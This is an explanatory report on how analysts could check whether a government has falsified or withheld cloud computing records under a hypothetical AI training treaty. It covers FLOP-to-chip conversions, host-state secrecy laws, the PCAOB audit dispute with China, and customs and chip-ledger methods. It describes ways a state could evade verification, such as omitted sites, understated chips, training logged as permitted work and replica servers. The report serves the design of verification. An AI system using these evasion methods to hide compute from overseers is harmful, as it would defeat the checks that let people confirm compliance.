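# Checking whether a government has falsified or withheld cloud records under an AI treaty

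## Cloud records, treaty declarations and the state that controls both

An AI training treaty, so far hypothetical, would commit governments to keeping the training of AI models below a fixed size. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers using large amounts of data. The largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. The chips sit in data centers, and their owners often rent them out as a cloud service. Cloud providers already record who rented which chips, for how long and, less precisely, for what work, so that they can bill customers and plan capacity. Several proposals for governing AI would also use these records as evidence that nobody has trained a model above the agreed size.

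A provider is subject to the law of the country where its data centers are located. That country's government, the host state, would also be the party that reports to the treaty's inspectors. This arrangement works reasonably well when a company breaks the rules but badly when the host state does, because the state has legal powers over both the provider that makes the records and the office that passes them on. An analyst judging such a state needs independent signals, meaning evidence about computing that the host state does not produce and cannot edit.

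In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. They assume the likely cheater is a well-resourced state, so verification has to meet a much harder test than company regulation usually does.

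### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

No treaty limiting AI training exists. The nearest thing is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence") that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026, when they also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that neither has enforcement or verification terms, and treats both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gave the agenda for the November exchange in Shenzhen as shared testing methods and a direct alert line. The main AI result made public afterwards was an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but according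 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither government appears to have published an account of the dialogue session. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, goes further than the diplomats have by setting out oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verification. It cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides need more research and testing.

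### Proposed limits and existing thresholds

Proposed AI treaties measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second instead measures a chip's speed.

The most fully drafted proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting development of AI systems much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would set a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and forbid any run above it. The limit would be 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring.

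These are low numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so their limit would forbid repeating work that companies have already done. They defend the choice by arguing that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They also cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, so a generous limit set today would be even looser by the time it took effect. The draft lets the treaty's technical body change the numbers, but either the United States or China can veto a change.

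Existing laws set higher thresholds than the draft treaty, and they require disclosure where the treaty would impose a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with any computing cluster whose peak speed exceeded 10^20 FLOP per second, the speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the same 10^26 FLOP threshold to determine which developers must publish safety documents and report serious incidents.

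### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

A limit in FLOP is of little use to an inspector until an analyst converts it into an amount of hardware, which takes up space and draws power. The conversion has three steps, and the analyst should write down the assumption behind each one.

The common unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, a quantity of computing expressed as a number of H100 chips. Scher and colleagues fix it at 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a number format that spends 16 bits on each value, which is close to 10^15. Chips in a real training run never reach that speed, because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. A utilization of 40% is a moderate assumption. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one H100 then performs

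989×10^12 × 0.4 × 7.78×10^6 ≈ 3.1×10^21 FLOP,

and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 32,500 of them. If utilization rises to 50%, the figure that Scher and colleagues use in their cost estimates, the number falls to 26,000.

Nvidia rates the H100 chip at up to 700 watts, but its eight-chip server, which also contains processors, fans and network cards, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Adding a tenth for cooling and power conversion brings the figure to about 1.4 kW per chip, a little more than the average American home draws. At that rate, 32,500 chips would draw about 45 megawatts (MW). Servers seldom draw their rated maximum for long, so the true load would be somewhat lower.

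Newer chips reduce both the number of chips and the power a run needs. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, does about 2.3 times as many operations per second, and an eight-chip server draws up to 14.3 kW. With the same allowance for cooling, the power per H100-equivalent drops to about 0.87 kW, and the same run takes about 14,300 physical chips and 28 MW. A state cut off from the best suppliers might use less efficient chips, which would need more power. The number of chips also depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues count a run by its FP16-equivalent operations or its total operations, whichever is higher. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format, so a developer training in 8 bits would reach the limit with about half the chips.

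The table applies the central assumptions (H100s, 40% utilization, 90 days, 1.4 kW) to each of the thresholds above.

| Training run (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring threshold, Scher and colleagues | 3 | 5 kW |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of older models, Scher and colleagues | 33 | 46 kW |
| 10^24 | Training limit, Scher and colleagues | 325 | 0.46 MW |
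| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,250 | 4.6 MW |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked), California's SB 53 | 32,500 | 45 MW |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a large industrial building, but one of 10^24 FLOP would fit in a room, so the MIRI draft also requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

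### What cloud records contain

The records that matter to a treaty are mostly ordinary business data. Allocation logs show which account held which chips, in which data center, and when. Billing records list the resulting chip-hours and charges. Customer files hold the customer's name, owners and stated purpose, to the extent that the provider has checked them. Usage metrics show how busy the chips were and how much data passed between them.

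An inspector can use these records to calculate an upper bound on any customer's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours used and the utilization. An account that held 32,500 H100s for 90 days used about 70 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilization is 10^26 FLOP. The inspector doesn't need to see the customer's code or data to make this estimate. But the records give little information about what the chips were doing, because training a new model and serving an old one to millions of users can produce the same bill.

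*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options for enforcing AI rules, finds that providers' existing data cover the core indicators that monitoring would need. Its main reservation is that the records are incomplete, because each provider sees only its own customers. They miss chips that an organization owns and runs itself, as well as customers who spread work over several providers. To address part of this problem, the survey describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at code or data.

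Outside auditors could also check the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes such audits among ten ways to check compliance with US export controls. It classes the method as novel, with medium effectiveness and relatively invasive access. Auditing is easier in that setting than under a treaty, because the US government is the authority behind the audit and the target is a customer or an exporter.

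### From the provider to the treaty body

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a design in which a developer notifies its host government or a designated international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the cloud provider checks that notice before it releases the chips. The MIRI draft would instead require each state party to report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Each party would also file a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list location, chip type, quantity and serial numbers where available.

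The declaration is the host state's formal report of its chips, data centers and large training runs. The treaty body is the international or joint office that receives and checks declarations. A national authority sits between the cloud providers and the treaty body. It collects returns from every provider, merges them and sends on the result. Much of the detail is lost along the way for honest reasons. Millions of database rows become a few totals, and the rows stay with the provider to protect trade secrets and customers' privacy. If the treaty body wants to see a sample of the rows, it will normally have to ask the national authority to arrange it.

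Arms control has long worked through intermediaries controlled by the state under inspection. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to China's civil nuclear sector, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside two Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. The essay considers this a useful precedent for AI, but concedes that regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law consistently. The nuclear comparison also makes checking AI look slightly easier than it is, because a nuclear inspector can measure the material itself, while a cloud record is only an account of past activity.

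Some proposals would bypass the national authority. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre suggests that chips report their computing use directly to an international agency, as well as to the organization that holds them. Hardware that rival states would trust to do this does not exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board records expert estimates for developing it that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

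A cruder way to get information about cloud customers without relying on the host state opened in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters of covered chips now need a license if they know that a foreign data center will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing. That amount is about 760 H100-equivalents. To show that they had no such knowledge, exporters should keep records of the data center's checks on its customers. Some information about who rents chips in one country is therefore held in another, independently of any treaty.

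### A dishonest customer and a dishonest government

Suppose a company wants to train above the limit and rents chips under several names. The provider records how many chip-hours each account uses, and the company cannot alter those records. The provider wants them to be accurate because it is not paid for chip-hours it fails to record. The regulator can compare records from several providers and add up the usage of accounts that share an owner. The company could keep the run out of the records altogether only with the provider's help, and the provider would be risking its business for one customer. Records that show no violation are therefore fairly good evidence that the customer complied.

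Suppose that the host state wants the run. It can pressure the provider. The regulator who would compare the providers' files works for it, and in many countries so do the grid operator and the customs service. Because the government can make the files agree, their consistency is very weak evidence here, although it was strong evidence in the first case.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% suspicion that a party has broken the limit. If a check has a 90% detection probability (the chance that it flags a violation when there is one) and raises no false alarms (flags against a party that has complied), a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If the suspect writes the records, the detection probability is close to zero, so a clean result is about as likely from a violator as from a complier, and the suspicion stays at about 10%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the starting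 suspicion, a clean result from records the suspect wrote would barely change it. Checking more records doesn't help if the suspect controls all of them.

Better record-keeping technology only partly solves this problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions cryptographic audit trails, which make it possible to detect later changes to a log. These trails cannot establish that an entry was true when it was made, or that every chip in the country was writing to a log. The board says that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification, and this applies even more strongly to self-reporting by governments.

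Scher and Thiergart propose a stronger use of records, which they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and verifiers confirm parts of it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work on hardware that both sides trust. The data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This moves the burden of proof onto the declaring side. It also requires inspectors with real access, computing facilities that both parties trust (a "tall order", in their words), and a complete list of the chips, because the registry can't account for a chip that isn't on it. MIRI's *Summary* of their report says some of the tools would be overkill for domestic regulators, since companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws.

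Physical visits only partly avoid this problem. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If private smugglers could attempt this, a treaty body has to expect at least as much from a government. The MIRI draft lets a party demand a short-notice visit to a suspect site, called a challenge inspection, but the reason for suspicion has to come from outside the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, designed to be largely independent so that a state which defeats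 one still faces the rest.

### The example state

The examples from here on use one invented country, called the example state, which has signed a treaty that limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP. It has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 14 data centers, which together draw 1,400 MW at full load, and no training runs above the limit. The limit comes from American reporting law and is a hundred times higher than MIRI's. It suits a worked example because a run of that size leaves traces that an outsider has some hope of finding.

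The average site holds about 71,000 H100-equivalents and draws 100 MW, so a run at the limit of 10^26 FLOP would occupy less than half of one site for 90 days. At 40% utilization, the whole fleet could perform that run in about three days if it worked as one machine, and it performs about 31 times as much computation in a quarter. The example state may lawfully own all of this capacity, which is far more than a violation requires, so its compliance depends on how it uses the chips.

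Verifiers must account for nearly all of the fleet's compute to rule out a run at the limit, which takes 3.25% of the fleet's chip-hours in a quarter. Confirming 95% of the registry is not enough, because the run could fit in the remaining 5%. If the state spread the run over a full year, it would need only about 8,000 chips, or 0.8% of the fleet.

At 1.4 kW each, the declared 1,400 MW would power one million H100s. The same electricity would run B200s equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. An analyst cannot tell these two fleets apart from a declaration that gives megawatts and a total but not the types of chip.

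The chips, buildings and megawatts are physical, and outsiders can estimate each of them without the host state's help. A gap between a declared quantity and the outside estimate may come from a violation, an error in the declaration or an error in the estimate. The claim that no run exceeded the limit is harder to test because outsiders cannot count FLOP from a distance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, either from chips or electricity that the declared work does not account for, or from people who know what the chips were doing.

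## What a government can order its cloud providers to hide

An analyst who doubts a declaration should first work out which parts of it the host state could have falsified. That depends partly on the law, because a provider that withholds records under a secret order usually cannot tell inspectors why. It also depends on whether anyone outside the state's control holds evidence on the same point.

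### Legal powers over providers

China and the United States host most of the world's AI computing, so their laws matter most. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body unless the "competent authority" approves. The law does not identify this authority (Gibson Dunn, 2021). The maximum fine for a breach is 5 million yuan, about $780,000 at the time, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC data security law a new milestone in data legislation* (2021). Penalties are heavier for endangering "core data", a category broad enough to include anything related to national security or the national economy. Violators can be fined up to 10 million yuan, lose their business license and, in severe cases, be prosecuted.

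Article 36 covers courts and law enforcement bodies, and a treaty body is neither, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to treaty inspectors. Under the translation in the Cyber Policy Portal, Chinese authorities also handle foreign requests according to the treaties that China has joined. An AI treaty could therefore include advance approval for a fixed list of cloud records. Without such a clause, Article 36 gives a Chinese provider a lawful reason to refuse an inspector, but it does not authorize anyone to alter a record.

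The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) goes further. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work as the law provides, and to keep secret what they learn of it. According to China Justice Observer's summary, intelligence agencies may also demand help from any organization or person. The LexisNexis translation of the *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) contains a similar duty to assist and keep secrets, which is the closest Chinese parallel to an American gag order. If an intelligence agency told a provider to leave one customer out of its treaty return, the provider would probably have to keep the instruction secret too. An ordinary company's training run would not naturally count as intelligence work, but an outsider would have no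 way to contest an agency's claim that it did.

In the United States, the FBI can send a provider a national security letter, a written demand for records that needs no judge's approval. Section 2709 of title 18 of the US Code requires a communications provider to give the FBI a customer's name, address, length of service and communications billing records if the FBI certifies that they are relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. These records probably do not include bills for renting chips. The FBI can also forbid the provider to disclose the letter by certifying that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as a danger to national security. The provider may still consult a lawyer and ask a court to review the gag order.

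Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct a provider to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The provider must supply the information, facilities or assistance needed in a way that keeps the collection secret, but it can challenge the directive before a special court. Congress has to renew section 702 every few years. The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026, so an analyst should check which version is in force.

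Legislators wrote none of these laws with treaty records in mind. Both American powers let the government obtain data from providers, but neither lets it order a provider to falsify a return. They could still cause gaps that aren't intended to deceive. For example, full system logs might reveal collection under section 702, and a provider would have to withhold those parts from an inspector. Classified government contracts are a more likely obstacle in the United States, because employees who describe such work to an inspector without permission risk prosecution.

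A government set on cheating does not need a statute, because it may own the provider, choose its managers or threaten its license. An analyst can learn from the law mainly what a provider can openly refuse to give and what it has to keep quiet about. A provider's assurance that it received no secret order is very weak evidence, since a provider under such an order would have to say the same or say nothing.

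### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The closest real case of a state keeping commercial records from foreign inspectors comes from accounting. Companies that sell shares in the United States must use an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator. Its inspectors read the auditor's work papers, the notes and evidence behind the auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. They do this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong blocked them. According to The Accountant, the problem arose because Chinese state secrets laws and rules requiring business records to stay in the country limited foreign access to work papers.

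American officials were already negotiating in July 2011, when the Journal of Accountancy reported that a delegation was about to meet the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the finance ministry. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, also brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for refusing to produce audit papers. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply. A judge ordered a six-month suspension in 2014, and four firms settled the following year for $500,000 each. The PCAOB still could not carry out its inspections.

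In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which penalized the listed companies instead of the auditors. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were obstructing it, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* reports that the finding covered 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, which together audited more than 170 Chinese companies that the SEC then identified. By August 2022 about 200 companies were at risk, with a combined value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

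China signed an agreement with the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, on 26 August 2022. Its terms allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, see complete audit papers and keep copies as needed, and interview anyone involved. For a small class of restricted data, such as personal information, inspectors could see the unredacted papers through a "view only" process. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, said in a PCAOB statement that the real test would be whether inspectors got the promised access in practice.

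To test this, the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to examine eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, according to its fact sheet (PCAOB, 2022). It chose kinds of audit that China had previously refused to show, including those of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit to the sample. They asked for documents in two batches to see whether Chinese authorities would meet both deadlines, and took testimony from witnesses they had chosen. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its finding of obstruction.

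Later that month, Congress cut the three-year period to two years. In May 2023 the PCAOB published its first reports, which found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Its next round covered about a dozen Chinese companies, among them Didi and NetEase, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Taipei Times (2023). The board has since punished individual auditors as well, including three partners at KPMG in China in 2024.

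Doubts about the arrangement remain. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chair to visit mainland China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards for inspections in China, and that continued full access remained the key to cooperation.

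The case shows that a powerful state can open records it once treated as secret, but this took 11 years from the 2011 talks, while a training run at the limit takes 90 days. It also took a threat to companies worth at least a trillion dollars, and a treaty body may have no penalty of that size. Auditors have to register with the PCAOB, so it always knew whose papers it was missing, whereas a treaty body may not know that a data center exists. A treaty body could still copy the PCAOB's method, particularly the practice of sampling first from the records the state used to refuse to share.

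### Four kinds of false reporting

The audit dispute was about open refusal. A government that controls cloud records could also report falsely, and what an inspector should look for depends on how. A useful framework comes from Baker and colleagues, who divide verification into four subgoals:

- 1.A: the declared uses of computing are accurate.
- 1.B: those uses, as declared, comply with the rules.
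- 2.A: the declared chip clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- 2.B: no large undeclared clusters exist.

If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place. The framework covers computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months. The example state's limit falls within that range, but MIRI's much lower limit does not.

The example state might leave a data center out of its declaration, which would be a failure of subgoal 2.B. A fifteenth site with 32,500 H100s, drawing about 45 MW, would be enough for a run at the limit.

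A government might instead declare the site but understate the chips. If an average site, declared at 100 MW, held another 32,500 H100s, its load would be about 145 MW. Baker and colleagues place this under 2.B as well, because they count clusters hidden inside known data centers along with standalone ones. The treaty body would already have the address, so inspectors would not have to search the country as they would for an omitted site.

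If a provider records training as permitted work, the declared locations of its buildings and chips are still correct. Its records might show 70 million chip-hours as serving existing models to customers when the chips were training a new one. This violates 1.A because the declared use is false. Recording the same chips as idle would instead violate 2.A. Inspectors can test a false description by re-running a sample of the declared work, but they can detect false idleness only by comparing the records with an outside measure of how busy the chips were.

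Refusal or delay can stop an inspector from checking all of the subgoals. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and that inspectors could presume it hides something worse, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. Deciding how strong that presumption should be is part of the final judgment on a mismatch. Delay can be as useful to a violator as outright refusal. The MIRI draft has states update their registers every 90 days, so a state that missed one update could finish the example run before anyone saw the overdue data.

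None of these four kinds of false reporting violates 1.B, which covers work that is honestly declared but breaks the rules. If the rule is a limit on FLOP, checking 1.B is mostly arithmetic once the declared figures are reliable.

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational violator will choose the one where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors had an 80% chance of detecting an omitted data center, 60% for an understated chip count and 15% for training recorded as permitted work. The system would then have about a 15% chance of catching a rational violator, even if better satellite coverage raised the first figure to 95%.

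The paper also notes an exception to the rule. A state could split a violation into parts that are each too small to trigger a check. In the example, the state could do half the run on 16,250 chips at an omitted site and record the other half as permitted work. An inspector who looked only for violations of 32,500 chips or more would miss both. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, such as setting each check's threshold at half the size of the violation that matters. That handles a split into two equal parts, but a split into four would need a threshold of about 8,000 chips, and errors in the outside estimates could easily exceed that.

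### Which evidence the host state cannot edit

To decide whether a signal is independent, an analyst should trace it from the original measurement to the treaty body. If the host state, or anyone who has to obey it, can change the data along the way, the signal is not independent. The answer often depends on whose copy the analyst has. A country's own import statistics are not independent, but its trading partners' export statistics for the same shipments are.

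The table applies the test to six signals. Its last column omits refusal and delay because the treaty body can see for itself that a deadline has passed.

| Signal | Who holds it | Can the host state edit it? | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs data | The host state's customs service, and those of exporting countries | Its own import records, but not the exporters' records | Omitted data centers or understated chips, as a national total |
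| Vendor sales | Makers and distributors of chips and servers | Records of domestic sellers, but not those of foreign sellers | Omitted data centers or understated chips, as a national total |
| Satellite images | Commercial operators and foreign governments | No, though it can disguise a site | Omitted data centers and, roughly, understated chips |
| Grid data | The utility or grid operator | Yes, in most countries | Omitted data centers and understated chips, if the data are honest |
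| Meters | The provider, or the treaty body if it installs its own | The provider's meters; sealed ones only by tampering | Understated chips and, in part, training recorded as permitted work |
| Insiders | Current and former staff, and contractors | It can threaten or coach them, but cannot be sure of everyone | Omitted data centers, understated chips and training recorded as permitted work |

Customs data and vendor sales can show that the example state bought 32,500 more chips than it declared, but not whether those chips are at a secret site, in a declared building or still in a warehouse. Satellite images show a site's location but give only a rough idea of what is inside. Baker and colleagues class these images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification because the images are less robust.

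Even when a state can't edit a signal, it may be able to stage what the signal records. For example, a satellite may photograph a data center that was built to look like a warehouse. The Super Micro indictment alleges a smaller-scale case involving replica servers. An inspector who reads serial numbers off a label has an independent record of the label, but that doesn't help if the label is a copy. For each signal, the analyst also has to ask how much it would cost the state to stage the evidence and how many people would have to know.

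Signals also need to be independent. If a state-owned utility supplies both the national grid data and the readings from a data center's meter, the two count as one piece of evidence. The same applies to two market reports based on the same vendor's sales figures.

If prohibited training is recorded as permitted work, only meters and insiders can reveal it, and both are inside the host state. This is probably the weakest part of most treaties that rely on cloud records. Meters that the treaty body installs and seals would help, but Baker and colleagues find that comparing their readings with declared work still involves unsolved technical problems and probably requires separate computing clusters that both sides trust. Whistleblower programs could start much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

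### Provider fraud or government order

If outside evidence contradicts the example state's declaration, the provider may have deceived its own government, or the government may have told the provider to lie. Which of these happened affects what the other parties should do next, because a deceived government can help investigate. It also affects the state's legal responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as the state's own if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A well-drafted treaty would go further and hold the state responsible for the accuracy of its declaration, whoever falsified it.

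Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to work out who is responsible for a violation. A cloud provider should notice illicit training on its chips before an international inspector does, and a host government should notice it on its territory. If the provider reports a customer, or the government reports a provider, suspicion falls on the party reported. If no report comes, the party that should have reported may be complicit. But a government can also report a provider as a scapegoat once it sees that inspectors are closing in. A report should therefore count for much more if it arrives before the treaty body has asked any questions. A missing report is also ambiguous, because a weak regulator may have missed the violation.

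American audit law also distinguishes obstruction by a government from a firm's own misconduct. The SEC explains that the PCAOB must determine whether it is unable to inspect "because of a position taken by one or more authorities" in the foreign jurisdiction. In 2021 it was fairly clear that the authorities were responsible, because the finding covered 63 otherwise competing audit firms, and Chinese law gave them all the same reason to refuse. By contrast, Bloomberg Tax's *US audit board chair presses China inspection access on last day* reported that in July 2025 the PCAOB penalized a single Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, for its own conduct, permanently barring the firm and its only partner over their audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies.

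The number of providers involved is weaker evidence in the AI case. A state needs only 32,500 chips and could get them from one provider, so a mismatch at a single company does little to clear the government. For example, an analyst might start by thinking provider fraud and a government order equally likely, and expect a mismatch to be confined to one provider in 90% of frauds and 60% of government orders. Finding just one provider involved would then lower the probability of a government order only from 50% to 40%. Finding several would raise it to 80%, because several companies would rarely commit the same fraud at once without someone to coordinate them. These percentages are invented, but finding several providers will shift the estimate more than finding one as long as a state can get what it needs from one company.

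State agencies' records can help distinguish a provider's own fraud from falsification ordered by the government. A dishonest provider can change its own logs, but it can't normally change the records of the customs service or the grid operator. If those records match the provider's false figures while foreign export data and satellite images contradict them, several agencies' records have been falsified too, and a government order becomes the more likely explanation. Corrupt local officials could produce a similar pattern at one site, so the analyst should check whether the altered records come from one city or from national offices.

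The government's response to questions is also evidence. The treaty body can ask to choose which records it sees, receive complete copies, and interview staff it selects. The PCAOB obtained these terms in 2022, and here they would apply only to the suspect provider. A government that has been deceived has good reason to agree, because it also wants to know what happened. It might still refuse to protect a military customer on the same site, so the treaty body should offer a view-only procedure for that customer's files before it treats a refusal as evidence.

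## Counting the chips a country should have

Few companies make advanced AI chips, and most countries have to buy them from abroad. Outsiders therefore hold a good deal of evidence about how many chips a country owns. An analyst can use it to build a chip ledger, an estimate of the national stock that does not depend on the host state's declaration:

stock = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − re-exports − retirements

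Each term is a running total up to the date of the declaration. If the ledger total exceeds the declared stock, the gap is an unexplained difference. Every term is uncertain, so some gap is almost inevitable, and the analyst needs to know how large a gap the uncertainties alone could produce.

All the terms have to be in the same unit, so analysts convert each chip model into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by the H100's. For example, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as about 126. Many published estimates compare speeds in an 8-bit format, while the MIRI draft uses FP16, a 16-bit format. The two methods give almost the same ratio for Nvidia's recent chips, but the ratios may differ for other makers' chips, so the ledger and the declaration should use the same format.

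| Term | Outside source | Who controls the source | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Foreign vendors' sales, export licenses, exporting countries' customs data | Foreign companies and governments | Licensed chips that never ship, vague product codes |
| Domestic production | Estimates from the output of chip and memory factories | The host state controls the factories' records | Unknown share of working chips, stockpiled parts |
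| Smuggled chips | Indictments, press investigations, market listings, customs mismatches | Mostly foreign prosecutors and journalists | Many cases never come to light |
| Re-exports | Import records of the receiving countries | Foreign governments | False descriptions of goods |
| Retirements | Assumed service life, scrap records | The host state controls the scrap records | Chips that the state reports as scrapped but keeps |

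### Legal imports

The best evidence on legal imports is the sales records of chip and server makers, which the host state cannot edit. But outside analysts usually see only a company's revenue by region, and the same revenue can represent very different amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, and these imports amounted to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were worth $2.5 billion and held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, at less than $18,000 each. An analyst who knew the dollar value but not the chip model could misjudge the computing power by a factor of more than four.

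Export licenses are also a poor guide to how many chips arrive. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which does about as many operations per second as the H100. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) cites congressional data showing that vendors asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026 and received approval for 879,868. The data list large orders for Chinese technology companies as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips. Counting the approved chips as delivered would add nearly 880,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, more than two-fifths of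 the stock that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025.

Vendors know what they sold and to whom, but they may not know where it is now. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced the serial numbers of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, with the required permits and an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte's records placed the rack in Malaysia until somebody found it in Shanghai.

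### Comparing customs records from both ends

Customs data cover every vendor, and each shipment should appear twice, as an export from one country and an import into another. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two sets of records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

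Some of that gap could have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and a dealer in Singapore sells it on to China, China can therefore record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Servers without AI chips also fall into the same broad category.

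The importer's records were more complete in this case, which fits the incentives. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting advanced American AI chips since 2025, so smugglers have a reason to lie to its customs officers. Selling such chips is legal within China, so importers there have less to hide. Under an AI treaty, a host state that wanted to conceal chips would want its own import figures to be low. The exporter's figures would already be low, so the two sets of records would agree and comparing them would reveal nothing.

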